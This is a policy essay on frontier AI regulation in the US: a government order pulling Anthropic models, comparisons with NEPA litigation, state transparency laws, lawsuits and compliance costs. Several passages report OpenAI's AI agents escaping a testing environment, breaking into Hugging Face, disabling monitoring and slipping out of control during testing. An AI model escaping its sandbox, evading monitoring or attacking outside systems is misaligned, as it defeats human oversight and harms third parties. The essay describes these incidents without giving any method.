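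The evidence that this jailbreak was dangerous is weak. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If these results are right, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after the shutdown. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in this result. But it also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

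Kessler told the House committee that the government makes its own independent assessments of frontier models. When members asked whether his bureau had analysed this model, he said that such work belonged to another part of the department and named the same centre. The government may have known something it could not reveal, but without written reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a secret reason was a good one.

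The shutdown also harmed security. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that organisations were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and that allied governments relied on Mythos for the same purpose. Both groups lost access along with all other users.

Several critics accept that the government needs some power to block a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing system but says truly dangerous models probably do need public oversight. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts whatever law an official invokes. That last condition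 matters because export law already had a more careful procedure, and Lutnick was able to bypass it.

### Did less procedure mean fewer obstacles?

The law did not require developers to get permission to release a model, but two leading companies could not offer their best models to the public until officials agreed.

However, Fable 5 was unavailable for less than the 30 days that the voluntary review allows, and far less than the years that an environmental impact statement usually takes. This is a little surprising, because the restriction had several of the features that cause delay under NEPA. It applied "until further notice", with no measurable standard that Anthropic could meet and no limit on how much evidence officials could ask for.

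The dispute most likely ended quickly because one official could end it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Anthropic and the government held intense daily talks. The models came back once Lutnick was satisfied. By contrast, a pipeline company that satisfies its agency may then spend years in court with opponents. The episode therefore fits the view that a vague standard alone doesn't produce NEPA's longest delays, which depend on having many challengers. But the speed also depended on Lutnick's willingness to settle. Because there was no deadline, the same letter could have kept Fable 5 offline for a year.

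Counting days also understates the harm because, unlike a review before launch, the directive made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 after people had started to rely on it for their work.

AI companies may continue to fear government action even though the shutdown is over. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. Under NEPA, agencies write longer studies because they fear lawsuits that may never come, and AI developers now have a similar reason to ask for permission that no law requires. The Center for American Progress thinks this is why OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. That can't be the whole explanation, since a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

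Ball's argument for procedure is consistent with his earlier warnings about NEPA, which also restrains officials through procedure, because the two approaches make officials defend different decisions. Under NEPA, an agency that approves a project must be able to defend its environmental study in court, while an opponent has much less to prove. The FDA rules that Ball admires require the agency to justify a refusal. A law could require the government to give reasons, meet deadlines and allow appeals when it blocks a model, without letting every outsider challenge a release. Such a law would do little for people who think the government approves dangerous models too easily, and those are the people NEPA's lawsuits were meant to help.

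This is only one episode, and politics shaped it, so it can't settle much. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* recounts that in February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company refused to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two sides were still fighting over that label in June. OpenAI had no such feud, but the government restricted GPT-5.6 anyway, reportedly because it had "Mythos-like" abilities. That suggests officials were worried about more than Anthropic. But OpenAI had cooperated before its launch, while Anthropic, by the official's account, had refused to pause. Anthropic's harsher treatment could be due to the feud, its refusal to pause, or both.

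## Could lawsuits turn AI safety documents into defensive paperwork?

The Commerce Department didn't need a judge to shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, by contrast, went to court, suing OpenAI on 16 November over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents had carried out in July.

Agencies pad environmental studies because they expect to defend them in court. AI developers might pad their safety documents for the same reason, but that depends on who can sue whom and what a judge can do about a bad document.

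### Who sues whom

In California's case, a government is suing a developer, OpenAI, whose agents escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). At least eight states were already suing the company over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

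Private parties can sue developers too. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in a California court. Such plaintiffs have to show that the product caused a particular injury. They mostly ask for money after the harm has happened, so their suits rarely keep a product off the market. They use safety documents as evidence, since a warning in the company's own files can prove that it knew about a danger.

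A lawsuit would closely resemble a NEPA case if an outsider sued an agency for approving an AI model. The outsider would have to prove only that the agency's reasoning was flawed, not that the developer did anything wrong. If the judge agreed, the approval could lapse and the model might have to come off the market while the agency fixed its paperwork. No US agency licenses AI models, so nobody has been able to bring such a case.

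### Could outsiders challenge a model licence?

A federal licence could almost certainly be challenged in court. The Administrative Procedure Act's definition of "agency action" expressly includes granting or denying a licence. The action must also be final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), that means the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. Permission to release a model meets both conditions. A government laboratory's test report probably doesn't, because it changes nobody's rights until someone acts on it. Congress could also exempt AI licences from the act, as it did with most export control decisions.

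Standing rules would keep out many plaintiffs, as they did in the mifepristone case. A plaintiff's injury must be actual or imminent, and judges usually reject one shared by everyone, such as fear of an AI catastrophe. Hugging Face would have a stronger case for standing if an agency licensed a model similar to the one that attacked it. A state might also have standing. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state sue over climate change partly because it was a state, though later rulings have narrowed that basis for standing.

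The FRONTIER Act's licences for private verifiers would create a smaller target, since an organisation that applied and failed would have an obvious injury.

A licence for an AI model could formally trigger NEPA, like any other federal permit, but the Supreme Court has limited which effects count. After the accident at Three Mile Island, local residents argued that restarting the plant's undamaged reactor would harm their mental health. The Court ruled in 1983 that NEPA covers only effects closely tied to a change in the physical environment, and that fear of an accident doesn't qualify. In 2004 it ruled that an agency needn't study effects it has no power to prevent. Under that rule, an AI regulator that can refuse a licence only because a model is dangerous wouldn't have to study how much electricity the model uses.

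Whether NEPA requires agencies to consider misuse is a harder question. In 2006 a federal appeals court in California held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a nuclear waste store. Another appeals court disagreed three years later. A plaintiff could cite the 2006 ruling to challenge the licensing of a model that might help someone release a pathogen. Courts might reject the comparison, but that could take years. Congress could prevent the argument with one sentence exempting model licences from NEPA.

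### What the Utah railway ruling changes

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) makes the NEPA comparison less worrying. The case concerned a planned railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in 2021. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 an appeals court cancelled the approval, largely because the Board hadn't fully studied the extra drilling the line would encourage or the refining of the oil hundreds of miles away.

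The Supreme Court reversed. The Board didn't have to study separate projects, such as future oil wells, that it doesn't regulate. Judges must also defer to an agency about how much detail a study needs, as long as its choice falls within a broad range of reasonable ones. A flaw in the study no longer justifies cancelling the approval unless there is some reason to think a better study might have led the agency to a different decision. Three of the eight justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board couldn't lawfully reject a railway because of what it would carry.

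Deference should shorten documents by reducing the delay an agency can expect if it leaves something out. In an invented example, an agency that leaves bats out of its review of a wind farm has a 10 percent chance of losing three years in court, an average loss of 3.6 months. A two-month bat study is then worth doing even if nobody cares about the bats. If deference cuts the chance to 2 percent, the average loss falls to about three weeks, and the study takes longer than the delay it prevents. It will take a while to see whether documents do get shorter, because agencies need years to finish the largest statements and may not trust the new rule until lower courts have followed it for some time. Deference also makes it easier for a bad study to survive a court challenge.

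A court reviewing an AI licence would probably treat the agency's technical judgments the same way, since the ruling rests partly on general principles about reviewing agencies. Deciding how many tests to require seems much like deciding how long an impact statement should be. But in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies. If Congress prohibited models with an "unreasonable risk of catastrophe", a judge would decide what those words mean, and nobody would know the answer until several cases had gone through the courts.

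Deference to regulators stops activists from picking apart an approval, but it also makes it harder for a developer to overturn a bad refusal. Developers could therefore face fewer lawsuits from outsiders but win fewer of their own appeals.

### Three state laws that leave out private suits

California, New York and Illinois have all passed transparency laws for frontier models, and all three leave penalties to public officials.

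| Law | In force from | Who can seek penalties | Largest penalty per violation | Can private parties sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million | Not for penalties; whistleblowers can sue over retaliation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No, the law expressly rules it out |
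| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No, the law expressly rules it out |

The laws are similar because the later states copied California's. New York's original version was quite different, but the legislature amended it in March 2026 to match, according to the privacy association IAPP. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), if Congress passes equivalent rules, a developer can meet some of its state duties by following the federal ones.

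From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, which neither of the other states requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois Senate Democrats say developers must then publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

Unlike the other two laws, California's SB 53 never expressly says that private parties have no right to sue, the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Its penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lets only the attorney general sue to recover a penalty. But California's separate unfair competition law lets people who have lost money sue over business practices that break some other law. A ChatGPT subscriber might try to use it against OpenAI over a missing safety report, but would have to show that the missing report cost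 them money, and could at most get some of it back along with a court order.

### What California's law has produced so far

SB 53 is the only one of these laws that developers have had to follow yet, and it is eleven months old.

A dispute about OpenAI provides the most useful evidence on published plans. In May the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promises to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

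OpenAI published safety evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which doesn't assess loss of control, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI calls that document the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and says its newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. So OpenAI seems to run its safety work from one document and keep another for complying with the law. This is the closest thing so far to defensive paperwork, though it involves only one company.

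If SB 53 distorts what companies write, it may make their plans vaguer rather than longer. An agency under NEPA can lose in court for leaving something out, so it includes more. Under SB 53, a company can pay up to $1 million for breaking a promise in its own framework, and a careful lawyer would respond by promising less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies can choose whatever rules they like and only have to follow them. A framework full of phrases like "where appropriate" would be hard to violate but of little use.

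New York's law may make it harder to retreat from a promise. If a developer updates its framework because it has changed a model, it must publish the new version and justify the changes within 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. But a company that starts with a vague framework will have little to justify.

Nobody seems to have measured whether frameworks are getting longer or vaguer. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list how detailed a framework should be among the choices California has to make. They think the law's main value is producing evidence about AI risks that later laws can use. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey also supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, because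 AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. His support is reassuring because the think tank usually prefers light regulation, but both reports mostly address whether the design is sensible, and a well-designed law can still produce documents that nobody learns from.

Incident reports are more likely to stay short, partly because no one can sue over a statement for being too short. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

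According to CalMatters (2025), however, these reports are closed to public records requests, and even the copies for legislators and the governor may have trade secrets blacked out. Until the state publishes its first summary in 2027, outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported or whether the reports are any good.

The public record may be thin. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's claims in an ongoing dispute. They also don't show that SB 53 made OpenAI more guarded, because companies under investigation tend to hand over as little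 as they can, with or without a transparency law.

The lawsuit itself might make other companies' safety documents more defensive. Boone reports that Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its October announcement that its agents had disabled monitoring. A lawyer at another AI company could conclude that publishing less is safer. But the state's main complaint is that OpenAI reassured the public too much. On that theory, a company that admitted its problems earlier would be in a better position, so the right advice is to be more candid. We don't yet know which lesson companies will take, and a lot may depend on how the judge treats OpenAI's disclosures.

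Enforcement was quick once it started. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the state Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued seven weeks later. The first page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. These older laws offered stronger tools, since a judge who finds a public nuisance can order a company to stop causing it.

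That power could cause delay. If the judge ordered OpenAI to rebuild its testing environment before training another model, the company might lose months. But the delay would come from how OpenAI tests its models, and a longer framework wouldn't have prevented it.

There is no sign so far that SB 53 itself has delayed a release. OpenAI released three models while allegedly missing the required risk tiers, so the law may have failed to get the document written, but it didn't delay the models. In Europe, however, frontier companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and the UK or not released them there at all, according to a June report by John Lidiard and colleagues, linked from GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) page. Europe's stricter privacy and competition laws may also explain those delays, so they are weak evidence about the effects of transparency rules.

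### What happens when only officials can sue

State legislators had already moved away from liability before SB 53 passed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a tougher California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois lawmakers added their ban on private suits by amendment. Banning private suits is a sensible precaution given NEPA's record, since the most damaging delays there arise because so many people can sue.

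The drawback is that someone in government has to notice a violation and want to act on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance and predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is roughly what happened. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's promises with its published documents and found the alleged gap, but it could only tell the press.

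The fines may also be too small to matter. SB 53 treats a developer as large only if it earns more than $500 million a year, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

New York City's hiring law shows the risk of relying on officials for enforcement. The responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one that appeared to break the law. In a 2025 audit, the state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

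Biometric privacy laws allow a rough comparison of the two designs. Illinois passed a law in 2008 that lets individuals sue companies for collecting fingerprints or face scans without written consent. Texas passed a similar law in 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. Facebook's users sued in Illinois over its face-tagging feature in 2015, and Texas sued over the same feature in 2022. Texas eventually got $1.4 billion, so a determined official can make up for a slow start, but Texans waited seven years longer for a lawsuit.

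Illinois's faster enforcement of its biometric privacy law had drawbacks. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, and a large number of lawsuits followed, many of them over missing consent forms. The hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints. Legislators cut the possible damages in 2024. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog in Illinois, because the dog recognises faces. If an AI law let anyone sue over a missing or faulty safety document, companies could respond similarly, by paying lawyers to perfect their forms or by keeping products out of the state.

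A law can give private parties a narrower right to sue. In California, whistleblowers can sue if their employer punishes them for raising a safety concern. This protects a source of information without letting anyone sue over the wording of a framework.

Illinois's audits are another substitute for lawsuits, because they let an outsider check the company's claims but not stop a release. The audits could also produce defensive paperwork. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. An auditor who fears blame and has no standard to point to will probably ask for more documents.

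California has a voluntary version. Under the state law SB 813, a company can hire a government-approved auditor, and the audit counts as relevant evidence if someone later sues the company over AI harm (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). That gives companies a reason to buy audits, but some will buy them mainly to show to a jury. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom also asked state agencies for recommendations on making independent checks mandatory, so California may end up closer to Illinois.

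### Would AI make the paperwork cheaper?

A model can now draft a long impact assessment in minutes, so the dentist who wanted help with invoices could produce one quickly. If the amount of paperwork stayed the same, that would weaken one of the main complaints about process-heavy rules.

Companies will probably write more if models make writing cheaper. If each page costs a tenth as much and they write ten times as many, they save nothing, and officials have ten times as much to read. NEPA agencies already pad their studies to be safe, and they have even less reason to leave a section out when writing it costs almost nothing. A 1,700-page impact statement takes about 34 working days to read at 50 pages a day. The agency could have a model summarise it, but then one model would be summarising what another wrote, and it isn't obvious that any person would have thought about the harm. Selbst's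 hope that assessments make engineers think depends on the engineers doing some of the writing.

Public comments have already shown what cheap writing can do. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A single college student had submitted more than 7 million of them using simple software. Two years later Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments, and the people Weiss asked to tell them apart from human ones did no better than chance. (Weiss told the government and withdrew them.)

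An agency can ignore duplicate comments, but it has a harder time with comments that each raise a different, plausible objection, because courts require it to respond to significant comments. A group that could once afford an expert to find three weaknesses in a safety assessment could now have an AI model look for three hundred. Some of those weaknesses would be real, which is the best argument for welcoming such tools. They could let residents who can't afford a lawyer challenge a rich company on more equal terms. In Britain, a service called Objector already uses AI to find grounds for opposing a neighbour's planning application and to write the objection letter.

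AI would also make legal complaints cheaper to draft, but drafting is only part of the cost of a lawsuit. AI can't give a plaintiff standing, and it may not help judges rule faster. A NEPA suit delays a project mainly while the parties wait for a ruling, so if more people sue and the number of judges stays the same, everyone waits longer. Lawyers also remain responsible for what they file. In 2023, a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

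How much this matters depends on what the law lets people do with their documents. Under SB 53, someone could send the attorney general ten thousand machine-written complaints about OpenAI's framework, and staff could sort them with software, read the best few and ignore the rest. If those complaints were instead lawsuits against an agency that had licensed a model, a court would have to rule on every one, even if only to dismiss it.

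## Would compliance costs protect the largest AI companies?

AI tools may make safety paperwork cheaper to write, for a start-up as well as for Google. But following a rule can also require lawyers, tests, audits and months of waiting. Critics of AI regulation argue that only the largest companies can easily absorb these costs and delays, so process-heavy rules would protect today's leading developers from new competitors.

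### Two ways that rules can help large companies

One argument is about fixed costs, which stay the same however much a company sells. For example, *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of mostly early-stage firms that put the average cost of meeting FDA requirements at $24 million for a moderate-risk medical device and $75 million for a high-risk one.

Suppose two companies, one with annual revenue of $60 million and the other with $6 billion, each want to sell one moderate-risk device. The $24 million for approval is 40 percent of the first company's annual revenue and 0.4 percent of the second's. If the larger company needs approval for ten devices, it pays $240 million, or 4 percent of its revenue. A start-up with no revenue has to raise all the money from investors.

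Most regulation has a much milder effect than this. Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards compared US industries in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size* and found that when federal restrictions on an industry grew by 10 percent, employment at its small firms fell by 0.6 percent, with no such fall at large firms. But they gave every restriction equal weight, and one approval requirement can cost more than hundreds of minor rules.

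The other argument draws on the theory of regulatory capture, which holds that established companies shape regulation to suit themselves and keep out competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely when technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the dominant companies.

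*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this doesn't require corruption. An official who talks only to large developers may sincerely conclude that a proper safety report takes a team of forty. The paper also observes that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

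The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It covers companies anywhere in the world that handle personal data about people in the EU, and it made them change how they collect, protect and use that data. The maximum fine is 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger, so a company that earns €5 million a year could in theory be fined four years' revenue.

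*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The paper argues that developers launch an app only if they expect it to earn more than it costs to make. Suppose a developer expects an app to cost €50,000 and earn €60,000. If GDPR adds €8,000 in costs and removes €5,000 in advertising revenue, the developer would expect to lose money and wouldn't launch the app. A developer who expects an app to earn €1 million would still launch it.

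About a third of existing apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2 percent. The missing apps probably included some good ones, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that quickly reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by nearly as large a percentage as the total.

However, Kollnig and Binns (2022) point out in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that Google had also begun to remove outdated apps from its store on a large scale for the first time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop.

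This is a serious problem for the claim that GDPR removed a third of apps, but less so for the finding about new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches also fell by half on Apple's store. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed, and one in seven had withdrawn an app. Still, the law covered so many apps that the researchers had no good comparison group, so they could not easily distinguish its effect from a general slump in the app business.

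Websites' use of outside suppliers, for services such as advertising, is better evidence of whether large companies gained than the fall in the number of apps. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, tracked more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, their use of these suppliers fell by 15 percent for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining relative to the rest. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect in advertising, which regulators examined most closely, lasted.

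Small suppliers can lose business even if they can afford to comply, because customers consider a famous company safer. A hospital choosing an AI system might prefer a famous company for the same reason.

Investors also became more cautious. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found that after 2018, European technology ventures made fewer deals and raised less money relative to those in the United States and elsewhere. The effect was largest for newer companies and those that relied on data. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that US investors also became less likely to lead a funding round or fund one alone. This matters because the lead investor usually evaluates the company and organises the money.

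GDPR is closer to Colorado's original AI law than to California's SB 53. It applies to companies of all sizes, and it made some of them give up revenue as well as fill in forms. A rule that covers only a few large AI developers should have a much smaller effect on start-ups.

### How approval affected drug and device companies

The strongest evidence that large companies can profit from approval rules comes from the drug industry. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American drug companies with British ones and found that FDA rules severely reduced research productivity at small American firms. The largest American firms lost a little productivity but apparently benefited overall, because they had fewer competitors and sold more.

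Large firms also get their drugs approved faster. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) studied 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000 and found that familiarity explained 30 to 55 percent of the advantage. The FDA had already reviewed many drugs from the large firms and knew how those firms worked, which could help a firm even if its safety record was slightly below average. Large firms were also more often first to treat a disease, when patients were pushing hardest for a drug. The study tested regulatory capture as an explanation too, but found no consistent sign that lobbying budgets or other measures of political influence helped.

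An AI regulator could easily develop the same habit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, according to CSIS. Its staff will know those five companies' methods well by the time a newcomer applies. The White House also generally left out smaller and open-source companies when it previewed its unpublished framework in August, Stan reports.

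Devices allow a cleaner test, because the FDA sometimes moves an established type of device into a lower risk class. Rogers compared these devices with similar ones that stayed in their class. When the FDA moved devices from the strictest class to the middle one, the number of completely new firms entering rose by 600 percent from a base of 0.1 firms a year for each type of device. That is roughly seven new firms in ten years instead of one, and the estimate rests on only 12 cases.

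Established companies benefited too. Fiedler noted in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* that an earlier draft of the study attributed only about 30 percent of the additional devices to newcomers. Strict approval had therefore been holding back large companies as well as small ones. The lighter review for devices in the middle regulatory class looks more like protection for established firms, because when the FDA moved devices from that class to the lowest, new entrants rose by 72 percent while established firms did not expand into those devices any faster.

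Serious injuries did not rise significantly after the first kind of change, and they fell after the second. But these were familiar devices such as soft contact lenses and ventilator tubing, and Rogers finds the case for review before sale compelling for risky, groundbreaking technology. The findings on new firms probably apply to AI approval, but the safety findings are weak evidence about frontier models because nobody yet knows all the ways those models can fail.

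Small AI companies might benefit from following larger ones through regulation. The first company to develop a new kind of medical device waits longer for approval than its followers do, and the delay can cost it more than 7 percent of the product's lifetime revenue, according to research by Ariel Stern in Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Small, poorly funded device firms therefore tend to avoid going first. In frontier AI, the largest developers usually go first, so they would bear more of the burden of teaching the regulator what to ask.

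### Whom the thresholds exempt

Most rules for frontier models leave out small developers. They do this with a computing threshold, a money threshold or both:

| Rule | Computation used in training | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Over 10^26 operations | Training cost over $100 million |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Annual revenue over $500 million for the full duties |
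| EU AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models | Over 10^25 operations, or a decision by the Commission | None |
| Anthropic's proposed framework | Over 10^25 operations | Annual revenue over $500 million, or over $1 billion a year on AI research |

A revenue threshold limits the share of revenue that a fixed compliance cost can consume. Suppose complying with SB 53 costs $5 million a year (nobody seems to have published a reliable figure). A developer just above the $500 million threshold would spend 1 percent of its revenue, and one with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent. The smaller company would still be at a disadvantage, but 1 percent is unlikely to put it out of business. A start-up below the revenue threshold avoids most of the cost, but it must still publish a basic report and tell the state about serious incidents if it trains a model above the computing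 threshold.

The exemption would matter more under a law that required approval before a model could be sold. A large company can sell its old model while it waits, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell and only enough money to last a year.

CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers, so a business that only uses AI, such as a dental practice using ChatGPT, has nothing to file. Fixed costs are a much bigger worry for these businesses under laws like Colorado's 2024 act, which applied to users. That act exempted some businesses with fewer than 50 employees, but a clinic with 60 would have needed the same kind of assessment as a national hospital chain.

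Some duties are difficult for developers of open-weight models, whatever their size. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which they can't do once other people have copies. A strict shutdown rule would therefore favour companies that keep their weights private. It would also hurt start-ups, even if the law exempted them, because many build their products on free models that they could never afford to train. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes a shutdown rule.

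### Which companies wanted rules

In 2023 OpenAI openly called for licensing of powerful models. Since then, large AI companies have disagreed about how much regulation they want.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and has since promoted its own federal bill. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards. OpenAI asked California's governor to let companies meet the state's requirements by following federal or European arrangements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million in August 2025 to oppose strict state rules.

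In summer 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

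A company's support for a rule is weak evidence that it would gain from the rule. Anthropic might support a rule because it fears catastrophe, already does what the rule requires, prefers one federal law to fifty state ones, or expects the rule to hurt its competitors. Its public statements would probably look the same in every case. Opposition is just as hard to interpret. If regulation simply protected large companies, Zuckerberg, who runs one of the world's largest, should have welcomed it. He may think that Meta would lose, or he may be wrong about what would help Meta. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups, but it has also invested in OpenAI.

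The drug study suggests another reason for caution, which is that companies can gain from rules they never asked for. In that study, large drug companies had an advantage that their lobbying did not explain.

New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluations of models, but legislators removed this requirement after fierce opposition, CSIS reports. California legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. These duties would have fallen on large developers, so removing them weakened the laws without keeping out competitors. That may still be regulatory capture, but it is nearly the opposite of what people worried about start-ups fear, which is that regulation will shut out smaller companies.

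Large companies can also benefit because the state laws that passed mostly require what leading developers were already doing. Those companies have the staff and the documents, while a newcomer that crosses the threshold has to start from nothing. Hassabis's proposal could add to this advantage if the largest members wrote the tests. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because Congress wrote the underlying laws and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

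### How long the exemptions will last

A computing threshold becomes easier to cross as computing gets cheaper. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and does 400 trillion useful operations a second (both rough assumptions), a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, not counting staff or failed experiments. Many start-ups can already raise that much. If the price of computing halves twice, the same run costs $3.5 million.

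This is roughly what David Sacks meant in October when he warned that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He would be right if the law's only test were 10^25 operations. But Anthropic's June framework also had a financial test, and if the bill keeps it, most start-ups would stay exempt however cheap training became.

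Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because they let a developer get the same abilities from less computation and stay under the threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics of SB 1047 argued that its threshold could end up covering routine work while missing smaller models with worrying abilities. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) reports that Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, writing that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous".

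Governments can update a threshold, but someone has to decide where to move it. From 2027, a California department must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. A separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper predicts that keeping such criteria current would be difficult, and suggests regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models rather than particular models. Governments already regulate banks and insurers at the company level.

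That would protect start-ups for longer, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. If ten people could spend $3 million to train a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, a law would have to cover companies of that size to apply to it. Hundreds of harmless start-ups would then need at least enough testing to show they were harmless, and would have to pay for it unless the government did.

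## Does the risk of catastrophe justify delay?

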